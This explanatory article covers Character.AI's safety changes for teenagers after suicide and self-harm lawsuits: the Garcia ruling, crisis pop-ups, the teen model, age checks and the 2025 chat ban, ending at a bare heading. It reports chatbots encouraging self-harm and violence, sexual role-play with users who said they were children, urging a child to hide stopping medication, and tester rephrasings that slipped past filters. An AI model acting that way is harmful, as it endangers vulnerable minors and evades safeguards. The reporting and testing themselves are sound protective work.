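# Character.AI's safety changes for teenagers after the suicide lawsuits

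## The app, its teenage users and the lawsuits

Character.AI is an app and website where people talk with AI characters, which are chatbot personas usually written by other users. A character might be a celebrity, a historical figure, a therapist or someone from a television series. Character Technologies, Inc. ("the company") owns the app and opened it to the public in September 2022. Many of the app's users were teenagers, and in October 2024 some of their families began suing over suicides and self-harm. The company responded with several safety measures, and in late 2025 it barred everyone it identified as under 18 from open-ended conversation with characters. Giella (2026) reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company had filed for bankruptcy by October 2026.

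Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a conversational large language model (a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next). According to the first family's lawsuit, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), they wanted to release LaMDA publicly, but Google refused on safety grounds. The Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an April 2023 interview in which Shazeer described his approach at the new firm: build the thing and "launch as fast as we can". In August 2024, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and hired both men back.

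### How a character works

To make a character, a user writes a name, a description and some example dialogue, then keeps the character private or shares it. At each turn, the language model uses this definition and the chat so far to predict what the character would say next. The first family to sue alleged that a custom character's replies depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, which matters when a court has to decide whose words they are.

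Open-ended chat is free back-and-forth with a character, by text or (since June 2024) by voice, on any subject and for as long as the user likes. A role-play has no correct answer and no obvious stopping point, unlike a request to an assistant for help with an equation, where the user can leave once the answer arrives. A good reply stays in character and keeps the scene going, so a character written as a devoted lover stays devoted. Because each new reply draws on the earlier chat, things the user has confided can come up again later, which can feel like being known. The company sold expanded memory as part of its $9.99-a-month subscription.

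Some experts argue that the software's human manner, long conversations and recall of personal details encourage users to bond with it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Teenagers may be more vulnerable to this than adults. In a June 2025 health advisory that the Commonwealth of Kentucky quotes, the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding. The company put disclaimers on its chats, but Kentucky objects that a character could undo the disclaimer by insisting it was real.

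Role-play also makes distress harder to spot. Users can write personas for themselves as well as for the characters, so a line about wanting to die may be part of the story, an expression of the user's own feelings, or both.

### How many of the users were teenagers

Before the lawsuits, the minimum age was 13. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. The Commonwealth of Kentucky alleges that until late 2025 the company relied solely on the birthdate users entered at sign-up, without checking it.

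Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, said in October 2025 that the app had about 20 million monthly users and that under 10% of them, or fewer than two million, reported being minors. Company records that Kentucky cited show more than 21.6 million US accounts created by 13 March 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Kentucky blacked out the account figures in the public copy of its complaint, but they appear in a notice that a coalition of state attorneys general filed in the bankruptcy case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) uses the same total for minors.

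The shares match well (2.1 million of 21.6 million is 9.7%), but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because one figure covers monthly active users and the other covers all accounts ever opened in one country. Both also rely on the same unchecked birthdates.

The true number of minors' accounts is very probably higher than those birthdates show, because teenagers may have reasons to claim to be older when they sign up, while adults have almost no reason to claim to be younger. The states told the bankruptcy court that the company had no adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025 and had likely misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult, Bot Mutiny reported. The amount is unknown. The declared number also counts accounts rather than people, and one person can open several. A July 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, found that 72% of American teenagers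 had tried an AI companion, but that figure covers all AI companions, not just Character.AI.

### The families' lawsuits

Five lawsuits by families matter here. What follows is what the families alleged. No court tested any of it at trial.

Megan Garcia brought the first lawsuit in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, the same day the company announced a crisis pop-up pointing users to a suicide-prevention line. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. Garcia alleged that he was addicted to it within a couple of months. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit the basketball team, and his schoolwork suffered. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and attributed his troubles to social media. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. On 28 February he found it, exchanged last messages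 with a character based on a *Game of Thrones* figure, and died by suicide shortly afterwards.

(The date needs a note, because the court's order misprints the year as 2025 and one later article gives the month as April. Neither fits. The phone was gone for five days in February 2024, and Garcia sued that October.)

Her case was about design more than about any single message. She alleged that the company had programmed characters with human mannerisms, down to stammers, filler noises and the moving dots that suggest somebody typing, and that many characters, when asked, insisted they were real people. Others presented themselves as licensed therapists. She also named safeguards that were missing:

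- any confirmation of users' ages;
- a mechanism for reporting harmful content;
- a way for users to exclude indecent material;
- a warning to parents, which she said would have led her to stop her son using the app.

The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, called the app an "anthropomorphized, psychologically exploitative product" that the defendants had intentionally marketed to children. In Senate testimony in September 2025, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

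Two Texas families sued together on 9 December 2024. One parent, identified in the case as A.F., has an autistic son who was then 17. The suit alleged that a character had encouraged him to harm himself and had presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. Part of the design complaint was therefore that the app set a child against the people trying to restrict it. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told senators that she was the second person in the United States to bring a product liability suit against an AI company. The other parent, A.R., sued on behalf of a daughter who, by the family's account, started using the app at nine and met sexualised content there. At four years under the minimum age, she is the clearest example of what the lack of an age check allowed.

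Three more suits followed in September 2025. Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Colorado over their 13-year-old daughter Juliana, who died by suicide on 8 November 2023, before Setzer's death. They alleged that characters had professed love for her and drawn her into sexual conversations, and that she had pulled away from friends and family. According to a *60 Minutes* broadcast cited by the Commonwealth of Kentucky, she mentioned her intention to end her life 55 times, and nobody alerted her parents or sought help. A second Colorado family and a New York family sued over what Kentucky summarises as hypersexualised interactions with their children.

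Both deaths came before the safety measures the company announced from October 2024 onwards, so they are evidence about the app in 2023 and early 2024 and cannot show whether the later safeguards work.

### The ruling in Garcia's case

The company and its co-defendants asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on that basis, without deciding whether the app had harmed anyone.

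The company's broadest defence was that its characters' output is speech, which users have a First Amendment right to receive. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she found that the defendants had relied on analogies with video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words count as expression, and she was "not prepared to hold" that they do at that stage. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI tool. The Tech Justice Law Project counts this as a rejection of the free-speech argument. That is a fair description of the ruling at that stage, but the company could still raise the argument again with a better explanation.

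The second dispute was whether the app is a product. Product liability law covers defective goods, and courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas or words. Conway ruled that the app is a product where a claim arises from its design, but not where the claim arises from ideas or expressions within it. The design issues she identified were the missing age confirmation, the missing reporting tools, the human mannerisms and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content. Garcia also complained about what characters had said to her son, but she alleged that those exchanges were possible only because of the design defects. This part of the ruling bears most on safeguards because it lets families sue over their absence.

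Conway also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, since the company had released something that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control it. She let the failure-to-warn claim proceed too. The defence had objected that Garcia never showed she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's technology, but Conway knew of no authority requiring Garcia to plead that. One claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, failed permanently, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at the son and his mother was not present.

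Google stayed in the case. Garcia had alleged that it contributed technology to the app and supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI's needs. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that these allegations, if true, were enough to make Google liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. The two founders had argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway allowed them to raise that argument again after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence on it.

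### The settlements and what they left undecided

In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, the company, its founders and Google agreed in principle to settle all five family suits. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, Nolan reported. Kentucky's attorney general filed a separate suit the same week.

The settlement left unresolved the hardest question in the case, which was whether the app caused the death of Garcia's son. Garcia could point to a decline that began soon after he started using the app, to journal entries about a character he felt he had fallen in love with, and to the timing of his last messages. This evidence suggests that the app played a part, but a boy whose mental health was already getting worse might also have turned to the app more and more. At a trial, experts for both sides would have argued the question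 using the chat logs and medical records.

No one had to prove that a particular safeguard would have helped, and it is not obvious that the missing ones would have. Setzer was 14 and Peralta 13, so even a perfectly enforced minimum age of 13 would have let both of them in. Knowing their ages could have protected them only if the company had offered teenagers something different, and it did not introduce its separate, more restricted model for under-18s until late 2024. An alert to parents might have been more useful in Peralta's case, since she spoke of suicide so often, but it would have depended on software detecting what she meant and on a parent being able to act in time.

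Conway's decision does not bind other courts, and no appeals court ruled on whether a character's output is protected speech or whether an app like this is a product.

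## The first safeguards: crisis pop-ups, a teen model and reports to parents

The company announced its first safety changes on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued, and added more in December 2024 and March 2025. Teenagers could still use open-ended chat throughout this period. The company tried to make these chats safer with filters and warnings, and to give parents some idea of how much their children used the app.

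### The crisis pop-up

According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, the company promised in its October post to add a crisis pop-up, tighter filtering for under-18s, a notice after an hour's use and more prominent disclaimers. It had also removed a group of characters that broke its rules. The company described the pop-up as "recently put in place", so it may slightly predate the lawsuit.

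The fullest description of how the pop-up worked is in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which Australia's online safety regulator published in March 2026 from the company's own answers. By mid-2025 the process ran like this:

1. The user sends a message to a character.
2. Software compares the message with a fixed list of terms about suicide and self-harm. This happens on every account.
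3. If the message contains a listed term, a notice appears that points the user to a source of help, such as the US suicide-prevention line.
4. On under-18 accounts, the company also runs a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) over the character's reply. A reply that the classifier flags as harmful can bring up the notice too.

Matching messages against a term list is quick and predictable, but it doesn't account for meaning. A list that includes "suicide" would flag a student who wants help with an essay on suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*, but it would miss a teenager who writes, "You can have my bike, I won't need it after Friday." A longer list wouldn't solve this, because every word in the bike message is ordinary.

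The classifier on under-18 accounts can catch some of these cases, if the character responds to the hint by talking about death. Both checks miss the hint if the character just says thanks for the bike.

In its first weeks, the pop-up missed much plainer language than that. In *After Teen’s Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, Harrison Dupré described a first round of 16 conversations that the news site Futurism held with characters offering support to people in distress. The testers stated suicidal intent outright, in many wordings. The pop-up appeared three times, in response to only two phrases, and the testers could ignore it and keep chatting. One of the characters had 1.5 million chats. Another discouraged a tester who asked for a hotline.

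Futurism chose characters built around suicide and mental distress, so the chats weren't typical, but a crisis notice mattered a great deal in them. The company declined to answer Futurism's questions, but after it received them, more phrases began to trigger the pop-up, which suggests that it was extending the list of triggers. The characters were still online when the article came out, and Futurism reported weeks later that the pop-up still rarely appeared. After the bankruptcy, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, called the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive", which fits the timing of the 2024 changes.

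The pop-up seems to have improved by the following spring. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), last updated on 10 April, testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults, with guidance from two doctors at a Stanford mental health lab. They found that obvious signs of self-harm generally brought up hotline information or another suitable response, but subtler prompts could get past the safeguards. In one example, after a tester described hearing voices and not eating, the character responded enthusiastically to a plan to go camping away from other people. Nothing in that plan would match a list of suicide terms. Common Sense Media didn't publish a count of its prompts, so its results can't be turned into a failure rate or compared directly with Futurism's.

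### The teen model

In December 2024, days after the two Texas families sued, the company announced a separate language model for under-18 accounts. It said it had developed the model within the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*. The company said it wanted the model to be less likely to produce "sensitive or suggestive content", even when a user asked for it.

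The most visible change was a stricter limit on romance. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* also describes a ban on editing a character's replies. A user who rewrites one reply can steer the ones that follow.

The company's Community Guidelines, which ConductAtlas excerpts, add that the teen model had "additional and more conservative classifiers" and that teenagers could reach only a narrower set of characters. Such a classifier typically scores how likely each reply is to be, for example, sexual, and the company decides what score is high enough to block it. A lower cut-off for teenagers blocks more harmful replies, but also more harmless ones, which can make an entertainment product less enjoyable. Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, told Axios that the company wanted its models to be "fun to talk to" as well as safe.

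The December post also announced additions to the time notice and the disclaimers. The Philippine news site Inquirer reported that all users would get a notice after an hour on the app, and that under-18s would have less freedom to change the setting. The company said teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss the notice. Characters described as therapists or doctors would carry a warning that they were no substitute for professional advice, according to The Jordan Times' *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures* (2024).

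The standing disclaimer under each chat told users that the character was AI and that they should treat its words as fiction. Common Sense Media's testers soon stopped noticing it. On every test account, teen or adult, they also encountered characters that claimed to be real.

### How the teen model did in tests

The teen model refused many of the sexual prompts that Common Sense Media's testers sent in text chats, but some testers found that the restrictions seemed to disappear in voice mode. One character took part in sexual role-play with a tester who was posing as a 14-year-old and had explicitly stated that age. This suggests that the company had not applied its text filters reliably to speech.

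Common Sense Media rated the app's overall risk "Unacceptable" and advised against anyone under 18 using it. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, called the decision to allow teenagers at all "reckless", Egypt Independent reported. The company's general response on teenagers' safety, given to the podcast Machines Like Us, was that it wanted a space "both engaging and safe" and had given teenagers a model with more conservative limits. This response doesn't address the gap in voice mode. In September 2025, Robbie Torney told senators on Common Sense Media's behalf that "minor tweaks or voluntary industry commitments" could not solve the wider problem (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025).

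The most detailed test appeared that same month in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action. The group's adult researchers, working with the advocacy group Heat Initiative, posed as five children aged 12 to 15. They registered every account as a minor's and stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation. Each persona talked to ten popular characters for 15 minutes apiece. The researchers then had longer sessions with the 26 characters that had contributed ideas and questions of their own.

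In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every four and a half minutes:

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The total needs to be read with caution. ParentsTogether Action's definition of grooming ranged from simulated sexual acts to excessive praise and face-stroking. The researchers sometimes brought up sensitive subjects themselves, and they may have increased the count by returning only to the livelier characters. They also didn't compare the results with those from adult accounts, so the test can't show how much harmful material the teen model removed.

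Some of the results are serious by any definition. Characters simulated sexual acts with users who had said they were children. One encouraged a 13-year-old persona to stop taking prescribed antidepressants and to hide this from her parents. Teenagers were supposed to see a narrower set of characters, but the researchers still found some billed as boyfriends when using accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 14-year-old. When the researchers published their own character, it went live immediately, apparently without review.

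In the same test, the crisis system blocked the 13-year-old persona's direct description of self-harm and offered a helpline. But when the researcher rephrased it in common internet slang, the system missed it and the character replied that it sounded nice. That reply was as bland as the one about the bike, so a classifier looking for harmful output had little to detect.

Messages from characters could also work against the hour notice, which reminded teenagers to stop. The researchers encountered no time limit, and when they took breaks, many characters sent messages prompting them to come back.

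The company replied to the *Washington Post* about two of the characters, which imitated the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan. It said that users had created them and that it had since removed them, according to a Mashable article that CCStartup republished. But the company's model generates what every character says, so removing two of them does not fix the cause.

### Parental Insights

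Parental Insights launched on 25 March 2025. It sends a parent a weekly email with the teenager's average daily time on the app, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) notes that the parent gets no chat logs.

A parent might learn that their son spent two hours a day with one character, but not whether he had discussed suicide with it. The summary would have shown heavy use of the kind Garcia alleged, but not Juliana Peralta's reported mentions of suicide. There is still a case for withholding the conversations. Common Sense Media observed that teenagers may use the app to explore subjects, such as sexuality, on which they can't get information elsewhere, and some would stop if their parents could read the chats. The company could have kept ordinary chats private and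 still alerted parents to signs of a crisis, but the weekly report did not do that.

The feature also depended on the teenager, who had to sign up for it and enter a parent's email address, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). ParentsTogether Action's researchers found that the option wasn't part of creating an account, so a teenager had to go looking for it. The feature was therefore least likely to reach parents who didn't know their child used the app, and the parents in the first two lawsuits said they hadn't known.

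Erin Teague, the company's chief product officer, presented the feature as a way to encourage "an open dialogue" between parents and children. It could probably do that for families already on good terms. Julia Freeland Fisher, an education researcher at the Clayton Christensen Institute, told Axios that showing parents high levels of use seemed helpful, because heavy chatbot use correlates with worse emotional well-being. She also worried that attention to extreme cases lets parents assume that only other people's children are affected.

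### What the company told Australia's regulator

eSafety could demand information about the systems behind the apps, while outside testers could see only what appeared on their screens. On 16 October 2025 it sent notices to the owners of four AI companion apps (Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI), requiring them to describe the safeguards they had in place between 1 July and 30 September. It expected truthful answers but ran no technical tests of its own. Its findings are most reliable where a company admitted to a weakness, because the company had little reason to invent one.

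The company admitted that it did not use sentiment analysis, which assesses whether text is positive, negative or neutral. This method can detect a conversation becoming more negative over many messages, even if none of them contains a listed term. But eSafety acknowledges that some versions struggle with coded language, and Chai argued that the method is wrong for fiction, where a sad scene may not mean the user is distressed. The company said it was developing a system to detect negative emotional cues and intervene in a crisis.

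Character.AI reported 37 trust and safety staff, including 16 moderators, 11 of whom were contractors. With roughly 20 million monthly users, the app had about one moderator for every 1.25 million people. eSafety judged these staff numbers limited for an app of this size. Automated systems had to do nearly all of the moderation.

It is hard to say how well those systems worked. When asked for error rates, the company replied that its methods did not translate into such a figure, though it did measure precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). Recall would be the useful measure for judging the crisis pop-up, but eSafety published no figure for it.

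Even so, Character.AI came out ahead of the other three apps on most of the self-harm measures:

| July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed users to help when a prompt mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checked prompts for self-harm | All models | Some models | Half its models | None |
| Checked replies for self-harm | All relevant models | Models it hosted itself | Some models | None |
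| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | 2 | No rule against it |
| Robust age assurance | No | No | No | No |
| Sentiment analysis | No | No | No | No |

(The entry for Chai in the first row is arguable, because Chai told eSafety that it switched to a model offering "resources and de-escalation" when it detected an intent to self-harm.)

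The 642 reports are worldwide complaints that Character.AI confirmed as breaches of its rules. A more popular app will collect more of them, so the total doesn't show that Character.AI was the most dangerous of the four. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI, compared with 1% for Chai and less for the other two. The reports also don't measure how often conversations turned to self-harm, since a teenager absorbed in such a conversation is unlikely to stop and report it.

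### The unchecked birthdate

Nearly everything the company built for teenagers depended on the age recorded on the account. A user registered as 15 got the teen model, the narrower set of characters, the classifier that could trigger the crisis pop-up based on a character's reply, and the option of Parental Insights. A 15-year-old registered as an adult got the adult version, which still had the term list, the disclaimers and looser filters.

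The company had no reliable way to tell when a teenager was using an adult account. eSafety found that all four apps relied on self-declared age, app store ratings or both, and that Apple's age controls took effect only where parental controls were switched on. Common Sense Media called the reliance on self-reported age "woefully inadequate" and argued that privacy-respecting age assurance was increasingly feasible. Stricter limits on the teen model could make the problem worse by giving teenagers more reason to prefer an adult account.

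All the failures that ParentsTogether Action recorded happened on accounts registered to minors, where the teen protections should have applied. Better age checks would have extended those protections to more teenagers but would not have made the protections stronger.

The company also did not visibly act on what users said about their age in conversation. One of ParentsTogether Action's personas had an account registered to a 13-year-old, the youngest age allowed, but told every character that she was 12, and the characters kept replying. The company told eSafety that it permanently banned or suspended users it found to be under the minimum age.

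## The October 2025 decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI spent a year adding filters, warnings and reports to parents, but anyone who registered as 13 or older could still use open-ended chat. In the seven weeks before the company withdrew it from minors, a federal regulator, California and a group of US senators took action on AI companions and children.

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the regulator that enforces US consumer protection law, sent orders to seven companies as part of a study, not an enforcement case. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC wanted to know how they tested the safety of chatbots that act as companions, how they limited children's use, and what they told parents about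 the risks.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, followed on 13 October, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. If an operator knows that users are minors, it must also tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Character.AI already had a crisis pop-up, a disclaimer and a notice after one hour, so these rules added little to what the company said it was already doing.

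The Senate bill, the GUARD Act, went much further and would ban AI companions for minors altogether. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it on 28 October (*Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The company announced its own ban the next day, when the bill was still only a proposal. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026, according to Hawley's office.

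Character.AI was also getting bad publicity. Three more families had sued in September, and ParentsTogether Action had published its count of 669 harmful replies. In October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 chats. The character kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child, according to the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*.

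### What the company announced

In a post on 29 October, Character.AI said it would at first limit under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day. It would then gradually lower the limit and end their access by 25 November at the latest (summarised in MLex, *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat*, 2025).

The initial two-hour daily limit was fairly loose. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites two company figures for average daily use, 75 minutes and about two hours. Except for the heaviest users, most of the adjustment would therefore have come later in the month.

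"We're not shutting down the app for under 18s," said Anand, the chief executive, in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Teenagers kept their accounts and could still:

- read their old chats;
- create characters;
- make videos and streams with characters;
- use Stories, a guided fiction feature.

In Stories, the user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as a structured plot unfolds (YPulse, 2025). Choosing between plot turns gives a teenager far less room to confide in a character than typing freely. But Anand admitted that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on the features that teenagers would keep.

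Anand told Mashable (*Character.AI*, 2025) that teenagers could also use their old chats to generate short audio and video stories. He insisted that sexual or violent material in those chats would not carry over, including any that the filters had originally missed, which the company would now have to detect.

### How the age checks worked

Accounts with a declared age under 18 were easy to restrict. To find teenagers who had registered as adults, the company introduced age assurance, which covers any method of estimating, inferring or verifying a user's age. It worked in stages:

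1. A model built by the company estimates whether a user is under 18. It considers the types of characters the user chooses to chat with, along with other data from the app and from third parties, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. PiunikaWeb (2025) mentions login information and activity on the platform. Another signal is whether the user has a verified adult account elsewhere.
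2. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, the company moves the account to the under-18 version straight away. Until the November deadline, this meant the teen model. After it, this meant no open-ended chat.
3. An adult whom the model has wrongly flagged can send a selfie through Persona, an outside identity-checking firm, to show that they are over 18.
4. If the selfie doesn't settle the matter, the user can show government ID. PiunikaWeb attributes this account of the process to a company employee posting on Reddit.

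The most intrusive check comes last, so most adults would never have to prove their age. Persona, not Character.AI, would handle the identity documents. Persona's *Verifying Age* recommends this approach to its customers and warns that "no single technology provides perfect accuracy".

The first stage is the weakest because its signals are indirect. The model may estimate that a 25-year-old who mostly talks to characters from teen dramas is 15. Anand told The Verge that somebody could always get around any age check, and that the company was aiming for better accuracy, not perfection.

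The system was also incomplete when the ban took effect. PiunikaWeb reported that only US accounts were getting the age assurance prompt on 25 November, so the ban still seems to have depended largely on self-declared age in other countries.

An invented example shows why even a good model causes problems at this scale. Suppose the app has 2 million minors and 18 million adults, and the model has to sort them without knowing their birthdates. If it catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it misses 200,000 minors and sends 900,000 adults to verification. A third of the 2.7 million people flagged are adults, because the app has nine adults for every minor.

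As with the classifiers that screen replies, the company can lower the threshold to catch more minors, at the cost of flagging more adults. All the percentages here are invented too:

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults sent to verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 1% | 500,000 | 180,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 200,000 | 900,000 |
| Low | 97% | 15% | 60,000 | 2,700,000 |

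Lowering the threshold from high to middle sends 2.4 extra adults to verification for every extra minor caught, and lowering it from middle to low sends about 13. Some of those adults would leave rather than hand over a selfie or an ID, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep the threshold high and accept missing more minors.

Unlike in the example, the model was needed only for minors who hadn't given their true age, so its usefulness depended on how many of them it caught. Anand said the company couldn't know the "real numbers" of minors until the model was running.

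### The company's reasons

The post said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", as K-12 Dive quoted it. This concern went beyond the earlier safeguards, the teen model and its classifiers, which were meant to remove harmful replies. If the chats could be bad for teenagers even without harmful replies, better filters would not be enough. Matt Navarra, a social media expert, made the same point to the BBC, saying the problem was bots that mimic real relationships rather than "content slips".

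Anand told The Verge that the decision was a "very, very bold move", because chat was where users spent most of their time, and told CNBC that it was "a bold step forward", according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* also quotes him as saying that it "wasn't a very hard decision". Both descriptions could be true if he meant that the ban was commercially risky but clearly right.

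In the Mashable interview, he denied that the ban was a response to specific safety concerns, which is harder to accept. He called it "the right thing to do" given the unanswered questions about the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers, and noted that OpenAI had recently acknowledged that long conversations can become unpredictable. But a company spokesperson told Mashable that staff had reviewed the ParentsTogether Action report, found that some of the conversations broke the app's rules, and refined some classifiers as a result. The company had therefore confirmed specific failures on minors' accounts before it announced the ban.

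Futurism noted that the post mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. Character.AI was defending five lawsuits from families at the time, so it had a legal reason to avoid presenting the ban as a correction of past failures. The company did acknowledge pressure from regulators, which was easier to admit.

When the app opened to 13-year-olds in 2022, nobody knew how years of conversation with an AI character would affect them either. By October 2025, there were also lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill. Anand's stated reason may still be true, but the timing suggests that it would not have led to a ban on its own.

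One of Anand's own arguments counts against the ban. He told The Verge that the number of under-18 users had fallen after earlier restrictions in 2025 because teenagers "went into other platforms, which are not as safe". If he was right, removing chat altogether would send more of them to those platforms. The claim suits the company, but Navarra raised the same worry independently.

### The AI Safety Lab

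In the same announcement, the company promised to set up and fund an independent nonprofit called the AI Safety Lab, which would develop "novel safety techniques" for AI entertainment. Anand argued that entertainment has different safety problems from other uses of AI, which is plausible because role-play makes real distress harder to recognise.

Character.AI planned for the lab to be independent, but its own employees would staff it at first. Anand said the goal was "an industry partnership, not a Character entity", and promised details of the founding partners and outside members within weeks or months.

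It is unclear what became of the lab, which does not appear to have named any partners or published any research by December 2026. Its only known source of funding became doubtful when the company filed for bankruptcy. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would close if no buyer made a workable offer to keep it running.

### How lawyers and campaigners reacted

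Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers for the families suing the company, said of the decision that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen another company "take responsibility in this manner" (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). He added that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done.

Megan Garcia was more doubtful, calling the company's age verification "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work. Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project and also represents families, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would check ages or protect privacy while doing so (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

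The staged checks partly answer the privacy objection, because most users never have to show an ID. But the model still has to analyse every user's behaviour, including adults', to decide whom to check. Someone who has talked through a private problem with a character might reasonably object to that, even if they never send a selfie.

Jain also objected that the ban left the app's design unchanged. Adults would still talk to characters with the same features that encourage emotional dependence, and she expected the next lawsuits to concern harm to adults. The company's own reasoning makes this objection strong. If open-ended chat might harm a 17-year-old even when the filters work, the risk is unlikely to end when the user turns 18. An age limit can still make sense, as it does for alcohol, but it reduces the number of vulnerable people exposed to the product without making it safer for those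 who still use it.

British child safety groups welcomed the decision but complained that it was late. Internet Matters said safety measures should have been in place from the start. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, said the company had acted only after sustained pressure and was "choosing to act now before regulators make them".

Kathleen Farley of the tech trade association Chamber of Progress saw the same facts as a success for self-regulation, and compared the ban to age ratings for films and video games. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an open-ended chat, unlike a film, can't be reviewed in advance. Nomisha Kurian, an AI safety researcher, made a better case for the change, telling the BBC that it separates creative play from "more personal, emotionally sensitive exchanges".

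### The risk of stopping suddenly

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but warned in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that teenagers might at first feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had just died. She said some suicidal behaviour had been associated with the abrupt loss of a chatbot, and she wanted parents to watch their children closely in the weeks after 25 November. She asked California's public health department to issue a public warning, but the department did not tell KQED whether it would.

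Garcia's account of her son's last days gives this concern some weight. She came to see his despondency after losing his phone as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One case can't show how common such a reaction is, and he had lost his phone as well as the app.

The company took some steps to ease the transition. Its spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, said it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, reduced chat time gradually, and given users lists of mental health resources and other forums for teenagers. It also announced the change on its blog, on Reddit and Discord, and in the app. Jones reported that some of the heaviest teenage users got a grace period of several weeks, during which they could still chat for an hour a day with the characters they already knew.

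Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told KQED that the time limits were better than an overnight ban but that a slower reduction would have been safer. He also wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and teach parents how to recognise dependence on a chatbot.

A slower phase-out would have given teenagers more weeks of open-ended chat, which the company was ending because it might be harming them. The grace period was a reasonable compromise in principle, because the heaviest users had the most to lose from an abrupt end but were also the most exposed to any harm the chats were doing.

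### What teenagers said and lost

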